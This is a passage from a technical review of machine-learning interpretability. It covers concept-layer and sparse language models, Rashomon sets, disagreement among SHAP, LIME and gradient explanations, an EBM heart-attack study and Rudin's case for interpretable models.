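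- *Validity.* Training prepared the model for changes of that kind.
- *Interpretation.* Each part's name accurately describes what the part encodes.
- *Coverage.* The named parts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Leakage violates the fourth condition even when the first three hold. The paper's example is a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The concept's contribution to a score can be exactly right even though its name describes only part of the information it carries.

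Validity depended on training as well as architecture. After the main training run, Guide Labs tried to make the model write about chosen concepts by adding their directions to the activations in layers before the concept layer. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however large the addition, because training had included nothing like it. The company then trained the model with such additions. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines relevance with fluency, the result rose from 1.02 to 1.15. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before that extra training.

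Coverage is harder to judge. Guide Labs measures the share of a score that comes from concepts by adding up absolute sizes:

$$\frac{|\text{named}|+|\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}|+|\text{unnamed}|+|\text{residual}|}$$

In the "loan" example, the named concepts contribute a total of 1.8, the unnamed one 0.6 and the residual 0.5. The share from all concepts is $2.4/2.9=0.83$, but the share from named concepts is only $1.8/2.9=0.62$. Steerling's average share from all concepts was 0.876 before instruction tuning and 0.893 after. Because these averages include unnamed concepts, they don't measure how much of a prediction a person could understand using the library's named concepts.

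Contributions that cancel out can also inflate the share. If the named concepts add 5, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the share is $10/11\approx0.91$, although the final score equals the residual. When the named and unnamed parts overlap, the same contribution can be credited to either one. Guide Labs penalizes this overlap, but its measure of overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning.

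Guide Labs tested the fourth condition with human raters. Nine people tried to name 100 concepts, given the words most typical of passages labeled with each one. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases and none in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

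The study supports the claim that the library's names make sense to people. It did not involve Steerling's explanations, so it doesn't show that the unit called "banking" encodes banking, or that the list of concepts helps anyone understand an output. To test whether the names match what the units encode, Guide Labs had a language model rate how well each name matched the words that the concept's direction favoured most. The average score was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 a match with minor noise.

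### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer contains 4% of Steerling's weights. Its share would be smaller in a larger network with the same library, because the rest of the network grows faster than the layer. It would make up 89% of a network with 10 million weights and less than 1% of a very large one.

Performance is a bigger concern. This table compares average benchmark scores, in percent, with those of other developers' models of similar size:

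| | Steerling-8B | Average of the others | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning, 7 benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| After instruction tuning, 6 benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs describes the first gap as about 10%, which is the 6.2-point difference divided by 57.8. The same calculation gives 26% for the gap after instruction tuning. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so matching them would not make Steerling competitive with current systems.

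Factors other than interpretability also contribute to these gaps. According to Guide Labs, the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and were trained on different data. Some of Steerling's weakness came from mistakes in training. Masking too many words late in the main run lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak, and a further round of training with lighter masking reversed the drop. Comparing Steerling with an otherwise identical model trained on the same data without the concept layer would isolate that layer's effect.

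Guide Labs did train such twins at smaller scales, with up to a few billion weights, and concludes that interpretability imposes a small, fixed penalty that doesn't grow with scale. The fitted curves are weak evidence for this. Taken literally, they imply that interpretability would eventually make models better, because with unlimited computing power the prediction error would fall to 1.86 for an ordinary left-to-right model and 1.19 for its interpretable twin. Guide Labs more plausibly attributes the steep curves to the smallest interpretable models, which consist mostly of concept library and do unusually badly, exaggerating the improvement with size. The curves did predict Steerling's error fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72.

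Removing the residual would have raised the concepts' share of every score to 100%. Guide Labs tried this on a smaller model, but kept the residual because the model lost too much capability without it.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

A network can also be interpretable without a list of concepts. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, in which nearly all the weights are zero. They kept only the largest weights throughout training, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models, instead of training a sparse autoencoder on a finished network. Each unit was therefore connected to only a few others. They also limited how many units could be active at once.

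The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could follow the whole computation:

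1. One unit becomes active at any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the second unit to the current position.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

This goes further than a concept layer because it covers every step from input to output. But the researchers named the units after training, as they would with a sparse autoencoder, and first had to find the circuit and work out what its units did.

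The researchers used their account of another circuit to predict a mistake. The model determines how many closing brackets a list needs by detecting opening brackets and averaging the result over the text so far. Two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but 0.05 over 40, the same as a single bracket over 20. A long list should therefore make the model underestimate the nesting depth, and the researchers confirmed that it did.

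The OpenAI researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current chips are built for dense arithmetic. They had not managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Steerling is hundreds of times larger, but its concept layer does not make the computation inside its main network any easier to read.

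## Equally accurate models with different explanations

A scorecard's points, a concept layer and a list of SHAP values each describe one trained model. With another random seed or another sample of borrowers, the bank might have trained an equally accurate model with a different explanation. This problem is separate from the ambiguity inside a single network, where several circuits can each account for the same output.

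### A family of models with identical predictions

Take the two identical income columns again, each with variance 1, and an outcome that always equals income. For any number $w$, the model

$$f_w(x)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2$$

predicts every borrower's outcome perfectly, because the two columns agree in every row. Data on borrowers can therefore never show which $w$ is right. But permutation importance depends on $w$. It is $2w^2$ for the first column and $2(1-w)^2$ for the second:

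| $w$ | Weights | Shuffle $X_1$ | Shuffle $X_2$ | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

An auditor of the first model would correctly report that tax-office income doesn't matter to that model, and an auditor of the third would correctly report the same about form income. Reading the weights instead of shuffling the columns leads to the same conflict, so it makes no difference here whether the explanation comes from building the model or from inspecting it.

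The last column stays at 2 because shuffling both income columns in the same order gives each borrower someone else's income. All the models depend equally on income and differ only in which income columns they use.

Real columns are rarely exact copies, but near-copies cause almost the same problem. Suppose the outcome equals $X_1$, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.99 with it. A model that uses only $X_2$ then has a squared error of about 2% of the outcome's variance, which the bank might not notice.

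### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

Models can be equally accurate but explain the same data differently. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty for a regression. In Breiman's example, three such regressions had errors within 1% of each other but differed in which variables mattered.

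Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose studying all the good models together. They define the Rashomon set as every model in a chosen class $\mathcal F$ whose expected error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model:

$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \text{error}(f)\le\text{error}(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\}$$

Model class reliance is the lowest and highest permutation importance that a variable has in any of these models:

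$$\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}\text{PI}_j(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}\text{PI}_j(f)\Big]$$

Fisher and colleagues usually measure importance as the shuffled error divided by the original error. That ratio is undefined for a model with no error, so the income example uses the difference between the two errors, which they also allow.

If the highest value is low, no good model in the class relies much on the variable, and the bank can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is high, every good model relies heavily on it. If the class contains only linear models whose squared weights add up to at most 1, $w$ stays between 0 and 1 and the range for form income is 0 to 2. Some perfect models therefore don't use the column, while others depend on it entirely. For the two income columns together, the range is 2 to 2, so every perfect model relies on income.

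The range depends on the analyst's choice of model class and $\epsilon$. If the class doesn't limit the weights, the range for form income has no upper end. For example, $w=10$ gives an importance of 200. In the near-copy example, $\epsilon=0.02$ makes the lowest importance of $X_1$ zero, because a model that uses only $X_2$ just qualifies. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the lowest importance is about 0.18, so changing $\epsilon$ by 1% of the outcome's variance changes whether $X_1$ looks dispensable.

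Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Outsiders can't inspect its proprietary formula, but a public dataset contains the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Fisher and colleagues trained flexible models on data from 3,373 of these defendants to predict the score from age, prior offences, type of charge, race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and unrecorded stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

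This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, and nobody can check this without seeing COMPAS. A factor can also be unfair even if it isn't the dominant one.

Considering every good model gives a less precise answer. In simulations with linear models, Fisher and colleagues' confidence intervals were two to four times as wide as those from an ordinary bootstrap, which refits one model to each resample of the data. When the real relationship was moderately curved, the wider intervals still contained the true importance at least 95% of the time, while the ordinary ones had begun to fall short of that rate. Both fell short when the curvature was stronger.

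### Averaging over the good models

A variable importance cloud plots one point per variable for every model in the set, so it shows whether most good models lie near the top or the bottom of a variable's importance range, which the range alone doesn't show. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends these clouds to sets that contain several kinds of model. On one task in the paper, the supposedly near-optimal decision trees included some whose predicted probabilities were worse than giving everyone the same probability, and some of those trees' variables had negative importance. These results are a reason to check which models a set contains.

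*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) reports how often each variable appears among the near-optimal models that use only a few variables. It collects all these models from one sample, unlike stability selection.

Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, measure importance across both resampled datasets and the near-optimal models for each, because they found that the set of near-optimal models, called the Rashomon set, is itself unstable. They drew 500 resamples from a single dataset of 124 rows and computed the set of near-optimal decision trees for each. The smallest set had ten trees and the largest had more than ten thousand. One variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, so an analyst would call it dispensable based on the first and essential based on the second.

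The method computes a variable's importance in every near-optimal tree for each resample, then averages the resulting distributions over the resamples. In tests on artificial data with four known formulas, intervals computed from one training set contained the true importance in new datasets 95% of the time. Every other method tested almost always missed the true value for at least one variable.

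They also applied it to 14,614 cells from two people with HIV, to find genes associated with a high level of the virus. LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. Model class reliance would not have singled it out, because the range for this gene included zero in 96.2% of resamples. No earlier work had linked the gene to HIV, so this is a lead for laboratory experiments. The researchers had first narrowed the data to the 100 variables that individually best predicted the level of virus. As with any filter score, this could have removed genes that matter only in combination.

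An average also needs a rule for how much each model counts. If $w$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average importance of each income column is 2/3, but nothing in the data supports that choice. Donnelly and colleagues count every tree in a resample's set equally, so a group of nearly identical trees counts many times.

### When different kinds of model agree on the prediction

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction have different explanations. The study trained three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, which had between 4 and 856 variables and came from areas such as medicine, lending and criminal justice. It then compared the SHAP values of each pair of models on the test rows where all five predicted the same class, which averaged 68.3% of rows.

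Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models did not have the same three most important variables.

Boosted trees and logistic regression made the same prediction for each of 200 people in an income dataset. The most important features were marital status, relationship and occupation for the trees, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have been alarmed only by the logistic regression.

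A further experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Substantial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Tree-based and neural | 0.509 | 48.8% |

The kind of model clearly matters, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Two models count as agreeing if both predict default, even if their predicted risks are 51% and 99%. Logistic regression was also less accurate, averaging 79.2% against 81.8% to 82.7% for the others. With LIME instead of SHAP, the gap between the two types of pair shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

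Thackshanaramana's central experiment compares boosted trees trained on the same rows with different random seeds. Their explanations had a correlation of 1.000, which Thackshanaramana takes as proof that randomness in training explains none of the gap. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two models were probably identical. Explanations of the neural networks, which start from random weights, differed substantially in about a third of comparisons.

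The paper also offers a theorem attributing the gap to interactions between variables, though curved effects can cause it too. For example, if repayment depends on the distance between a borrower's age and 45, trees will use age but a straight line can't, with or without interactions.

To show which explanations are safe to report, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation $\rho$ between the explanations $\varphi$ that $k$ models give for one applicant $x$:

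$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(\varphi_i(x),\varphi_j(x)\big)$$

The test computed the score from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. The fifth agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. These figures come from the same datasets that Thackshanaramana used to set the thresholds, so the score may do worse on other datasets.

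The score also depends on which models the analyst includes. With four tree-based models and a linear model, six of the ten pairs consist of two tree-based models. If those six pairs have a correlation of 0.95 and the other four have 0.4, the score is $(6\times0.95+4\times0.4)/10=0.73$. That counts as reliable, although the linear model disagrees with all the others.

### Different methods on one model

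Explanations of a single model can also conflict. For the applicant refused under the bank's two-term formula, the gradients are 0.4 for income and −0.6 for missed payments, so missed payments rank first. Multiplying each gradient by her input gives 2.0 and −1.2, so income ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input, while the product measures the size of a term in the formula.

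*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured such conflicts between LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. It used six measures of agreement, including feature agreement, which is the share of the top $k$ variables that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, which is the share that also have the same position. If one method ranks income, missed payments and age in that order and another swaps the first two, feature agreement is 3/3 but rank agreement is 1/3.

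For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some defendants. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Judging by the bank's formula, this may be because only the second pair takes the size of the input into account. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP when they scored large regions of the image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad when they scored single pixels.

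Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements. In a separate study, they showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When SHAP was one of the two, participants chose it 66.7% of the time, while they chose gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. They gave three main kinds of reason:

- One method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%).
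- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP suit tables (23%).

Choosing between explanations by intuition defeats much of their purpose. A hospital needed to know that a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective, but a doctor who chose by intuition would have rejected an accurate report of this.

According to the paper's summary, 86% of responses either relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or gave no idea how to resolve the conflict. That figure covers only the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no method, and 14% (two people) proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

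Choosing between explanations starts with deciding what the explanation is for. If two explanations of the same model disagree, someone with access to the model can change an input and see which explanation predicted the result. This test can't settle a disagreement between explanations of two different models, because each may be faithful to its own model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree on it. The analyst then doesn't have to choose between methods, but the methods can agree and still be wrong.

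### Refitting a transparent model

A bank that uses a transparent model and reports the model's own terms avoids conflicts between explanation methods, but not conflicts between the explanations of different models. The logistic regressions in Thackshanaramana's study were transparent, and their SHAP values only restated the regressions' terms, but these explanations still conflicted with those of the tree models.

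Single decision trees are easy to read but especially sensitive to changes in the data. The bank's tree for ten applicants starts with income. Only one of the five applicants who repaid had missed a payment. Suppose she earns 55,000. If she had defaulted instead, the best income split would leave an impurity of 0.267, but splitting on missed payments would leave only 0.16, so the tree would start with missed payments.

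Suppose a new applicant earns 20,000 and has missed a payment. Both trees reject her at the first split, one because of her income and the other because of her missed payment. Each reason correctly describes its own tree, but which one she is given depends on one other borrower's default.

Larger samples make such reversals rarer but don't eliminate them. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review for physicists, warns that a small change in the training sample can produce a drastically different tree. With enough data, the different trees perform equally well, so you can't tell from accuracy that the explanation has changed.

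*Approximation Trees* (2018) trained trees to imitate a more complicated model and did this 100 times. Almost every six-layer tree had a unique structure. A modified procedure, which generated more artificial rows until it could choose each split with confidence, produced only a few common structures. The modified procedure works when a model can label unlimited artificial rows, but a bank, for example, can't generate new borrowers with real outcomes.

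Even the best possible tree can give an unrepresentative ranking. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked variables by how much worse the best tree became without each one, then compared this with a ranking based on the best 10,000 trees. The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

| Dataset | Best tree | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
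| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |

On the bank data, the ranking from the best tree was slightly worse than a random one. A hundred trees were enough to recover much of the ranking produced by 10,000 trees.

Models other than trees also have this problem. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) tested popular global explanations on many tabular datasets by making small random changes to the data or the algorithm. The explanations were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. A model's accuracy was not associated with the stability of its explanation, so the bank can't treat a good test score as evidence that its list of important variables would stay much the same if it refit the model.

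Checking whether predictions stay the same can also miss a change in explanation. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates the uncertainty in the default rates of a tree's final groups from the uncertainty in its splits. It measures the uncertainty in the splits as the variance of an applicant's predicted risk across refitted trees. The two trees above both predict default for the applicant who earns 20,000, so that variance is zero for her, even though the reason for the prediction changes.

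*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) instead compares the trees' paths, the sequences of questions that lead to each final group, and picks the most stable trees from a collection. A bank could use this to choose a tree whose questions are less likely to change at the next refit. That tree would still be one of many good ones, and the bank would need to look at the others before claiming that its questions show why borrowers default.

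## Direct comparisons of the two routes

A disagreement between two explanations doesn't alone show which one is wrong. To find out, researchers need a model or dataset for which they already know the right answer. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) can serve as such a model, because its terms show exactly how it computes each prediction.

### Post-hoc scores against an EBM's own scores

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used an EBM to test SHAP and LIME. Their data came from 442,067 people who answered a US health survey in 2022, 5.7% of whom reported a past heart attack. They ranked the variables by the EBM's exact importance scores, which average the size of each term over many people, and used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with those from post-hoc methods. If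 there are no ties, two rankings put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs of variables in the same order.

| Method | Model it explained | Samples | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | EBM | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP | EBM | 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME | EBM | any number | about 0.63 | 81% |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.884 | 94% |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for any model by running it on altered inputs, while TreeSHAP calculates them from a tree's splits. The samples appear to be the people whose explanations the software averaged. If so, part of KernelSHAP's error at 25 samples is sampling error, which more computing can reduce. Even with unlimited samples, its agreement with the EBM's own scores might not reach 1, because the EBM scores each pair term separately and SHAP divides each pair's contribution between the two variables.

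The TreeSHAP figure compares an explanation of XGBoost with the scores of an EBM, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. The two models made very similar predictions but may have used the variables differently, so TreeSHAP could score 0.884 even if it described XGBoost perfectly. For example, the survey data include height, weight and body mass index, any two of which determine the third, so the models could get the same information from different variables.

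LIME did explain the EBM itself, but it estimates a different quantity from the EBM's score. Suppose one variable's term is −0.5 for the younger half of the population and +0.5 for the older half, which gives it an EBM score of 0.5. Another variable's term rises steadily from −0.4 to +0.4, which gives it a score of 0.2. If LIME is fitted only to a small neighbourhood around each person, it finds no slope in the first term for almost everyone and a clear slope in the second. It would then rank the second variable higher, even though it described both terms correctly.

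LIME found about six of the ten most important variables in the comparison by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who say it got roughly half of them wrong. They base this on a Jaccard index of 0.45, the number of variables in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of ten that share six variables have an index of $6/14=0.43$.

These results support reading the scores directly when the model is an EBM. They are weaker evidence about how well SHAP explains a model that isn't additive, because such a model has no exact scores to compare against.

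### Two variables that inflated every model

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also compared the EBM's accuracy with that of nine other models. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who has had a heart attack than to a random person who hasn't. With all 39 variables, every model scored between 0.8905 and 0.8933, close to the 0.89 reported in many earlier studies.

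Two of those variables were a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and whether the person had had a chest CT scan. Doctors often order scans and diagnose heart disease because of a heart attack, so these answers can reveal the outcome, a problem called target leakage. Without the two variables, every model lost between 0.049 and 0.051.

Neither route would have exposed the leak without outside knowledge. An EBM's curve and a SHAP value can both correctly show that the model relies on angina, but neither shows whether the diagnosis came before or after the heart attack. The survey answers don't establish the order either, and angina does often come first. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers could reasonably disagree about which features count as leaks.

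After Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the two variables, the EBM scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for the best model and 0.8405 for logistic regression. They had decided in advance to call the EBM "non-inferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of 0.005 or more, and it passed against all nine alternatives. But only 0.0045 separated the best of the ten models from the worst, so almost any of them would have come close to passing. The EBM lost almost no accuracy here, on a task where complex models had little to gain.

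The EBM was also much faster, scoring 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds. The most accurate alternative, TabICL, took 1,154 seconds. TabICL is a large pretrained network that makes predictions for new tables without further training.

### Repairing a sex gap by editing terms

At a threshold chosen to catch at least 85% of past heart attacks, the EBM detected 75.4% of women's and 89.0% of men's. Over five random splits of the data, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tried several repairs:

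| Change | Gap in detection | People without a heart attack whom the model cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 points | 67.9% |
| Halve the terms that involve sex | 4.1 points | 67.0% |
| Delete those terms | 4.3 points | 64.8% |
| Edit the terms and adjust each sex's starting score | 1.0 point | 66.4% |
| Use a separate threshold for each sex | 1.3 points | 66.3% |
| Reweight the training rows and refit | 0.9 points | 66.2% |

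In the second and third repairs, deleting the terms did no better than halving them. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that other variables account for most of the disparity, but it is more likely that deletion overcorrected. Halving the terms removed 8.7 points from the gap. Removing another 8.7 would bring it to −4.6, meaning that women's heart attacks would be detected more often than men's. The study seems to report only the size of the gap, so −4.6 would appear as 4.6, close to the 4.3 observed after deletion.

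Adjusting a group's starting score has the same effect as changing its threshold. Adding 0.5 to every woman's log odds flags the same women as lowering the women's threshold by 0.5. This is why the full repair did no better than separate thresholds, which also reduced XGBoost's gap to 1.1 points. An EBM's advantage is that an auditor can see which terms someone changed and reverse the edits.

### Built-in and post-hoc importance for text

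In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared the two routes on restaurant reviews, film reviews and a set of genuine and fake hotel reviews. They used each model's built-in scores: the gain in XGBoost, the attention weights in an LSTM and in BERT, and the weights of a linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies a text by a weighted sum over its words. They then applied LIME and SHAP to the same models and compared the words that each method ranked highest.

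Different models shared more of their important words under post-hoc methods, especially LIME, than under built-in ones. For one review of a burrito restaurant, the top ten words for the SVM and the LSTM had five in common when ranked by built-in scores, including "fresh" and "favorite", and six when ranked by LIME. Lai and colleagues suggest that LIME finds more agreement because it uses only a model's predictions. Built-in scores also differ in kind, since a weight, a gain and an attention weight measure different things, so some of the disagreement between them may come from the measures rather than the models.

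Because the SVM is linear, its weights can be used to check LIME's explanations. For the burrito review, LIME found only five of the ten words with the largest weights, and it also chose "the", "be" and "you". But the SVM produced only a class, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME just two possible values, 0.999 for a positive review and 0.001 for a negative one. If removing a few words rarely changes the class, LIME gets the same value almost every time and can't identify which words matter.

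Lai and colleagues found that two models that gave a text the same label didn't always rely on more similar words than two models that disagreed. For the hotel reviews, explanations were less similar when the models agreed. LIME and SHAP explanations were also no more similar to each other than to the built-in scores.

Using the same post-hoc method for every model is still convenient for comparing them. *Improving Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that a decision tree's own importance scores are more faithful, but uses SHAP so that scores are comparable across all its models. The results of Lai and colleagues are a reason for caution, because a shared method can make models look more similar than they are.

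### Tests with known relevant variables

With artificial data, researchers know which variables matter because they wrote the formula. Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, generated outcomes from a small regression tree that used three of six variables. This table shows how each method divided the importance with 5,000 rows and a low level of noise:

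| | Main variable | Two weaker variables | Three irrelevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of explained variance | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Single pruned tree (CART) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| XGBoost's own score | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| SHAP on the same XGBoost model | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

SHAP's shares should differ from the first row even for a model that had learned the tree exactly, because SHAP averages the sizes of contributions, while variance uses their squares. For such a model, the shares would be about 0.67, 0.33 and 0. SHAP therefore underestimates the main variable by less than it appears to, but the irrelevant variables should get zero under either definition.

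The last two rows compare the routes on the same model. The construction-time score assigned much less importance to the irrelevant variables than SHAP did. With more noise, the figures were 0.10 for XGBoost's score and 0.32 for SHAP. Squaring again accounts for part of the difference. If an irrelevant variable moves predictions a tenth as much as a relevant one, it gets 9% of the total when the sizes are added and 1% when their squares are added. XGBoost did use the irrelevant variables, so SHAP may have described the model correctly. An analyst who wants to discard useless variables would still do better with the construction-time score here.

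The single tree's near-perfect result comes from an easy test, since a tree generated the data. Dunn and colleagues work for Interpretable AI, which makes software for finding the best possible tree, and they present that software as the strongest method. Their software needed fewer rows than CART to reject irrelevant variables, but with 5,000 rows the two were almost identical in this test.

Other tests of SHAP gave conflicting results. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tested explanation methods on additive models whose exact contributions were known. SHAP came closest to them, often by several orders of magnitude, while LIME failed to explain many of the models. Every method became less accurate as the number of variables and interactions grew. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) trained decision trees on data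 from simple logical functions. No method matched the true importances on average. LIME assigned importance to irrelevant variables, and SHAP assigned more importance to one variable of an exclusive-or pair than to the other.

The two tests compared explanations with different correct answers. In the 2023 test, the correct answer was what a known model computes, and SHAP mostly recovered it. The 2025 test compared explanations of trained trees with the function that generated the data, which a tree may not have learned exactly. A method can therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second even if it calculates its scores correctly.

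### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models people can read, instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. Her main reasons are accuracy and faithfulness.

Rudin argues that complex models are usually little more accurate than simpler ones on tables with meaningful variables. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. The team gained far more by using the results to find and correct errors in the data. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring challenge asked for a black box with an explanation, but an additive model won one of the prizes, and she reports that black boxes predicted no better on that data.

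Rudin also gives a reason to expect this. If many different models predict about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple enough to read. On this argument, a large Rashomon set makes readable models possible, even though it also makes any single explanation look arbitrary. The argument doesn't provide a method for finding a readable model, and Rudin acknowledges that the search can be computationally hard and that many organisations lack staff who can do it.

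Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" because they can't be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. If a simple model imitates a black box correctly 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody knows in which cases.

This argument works well against explanations that use a second model to imitate the original. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, the reoffending score, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation could use race even if COMPAS doesn't. But the argument doesn't cover narrower explanations. The statement "With one fewer missed payment, this applicant would have been approved" can be exactly right about a neural network without replacing it, and anyone with access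 to the network can check the statement with one run.

COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of a needless black box. It uses more than 130 factors, and if staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data. The CORELS method found a three-rule model that used only age, sex and the number of past offences and was about as accurate on the Broward County data. But Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against keeping models secret than against making them complex.

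Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would at least show whether the added complexity brings any gain in accuracy.

### Images, language and the price of transparency

The accuracy argument is much weaker for text and images. Lai and colleagues reported these accuracies for a readable linear model and for BERT:

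| Task | Linear SVM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 92.3% | 95.5% |
| Film reviews | 80.8% | 92.2% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 86.3% | 90.9% |

On film reviews, choosing the linear model would raise the share of wrong labels from 7.8% to 19.2%, probably because it gives a word the same weight whatever the surrounding words and so handles phrases like "not good" badly. Steerling-8B, which has a concept layer, also performed worse than other models of its size.

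Rudin limits her strongest claim to tabular data. For images, she proposes networks that classify by comparison. To identify a bird's species, such a network compares parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a clay-colored sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. As in a concept bottleneck, only the last step is readable, so a birdwatcher may not be able to see why the network scores two throats as similar.

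### People who misread transparent models

A readable model may not help the people who read it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Most of the experiments also varied whether the model used two variables or eight. All versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

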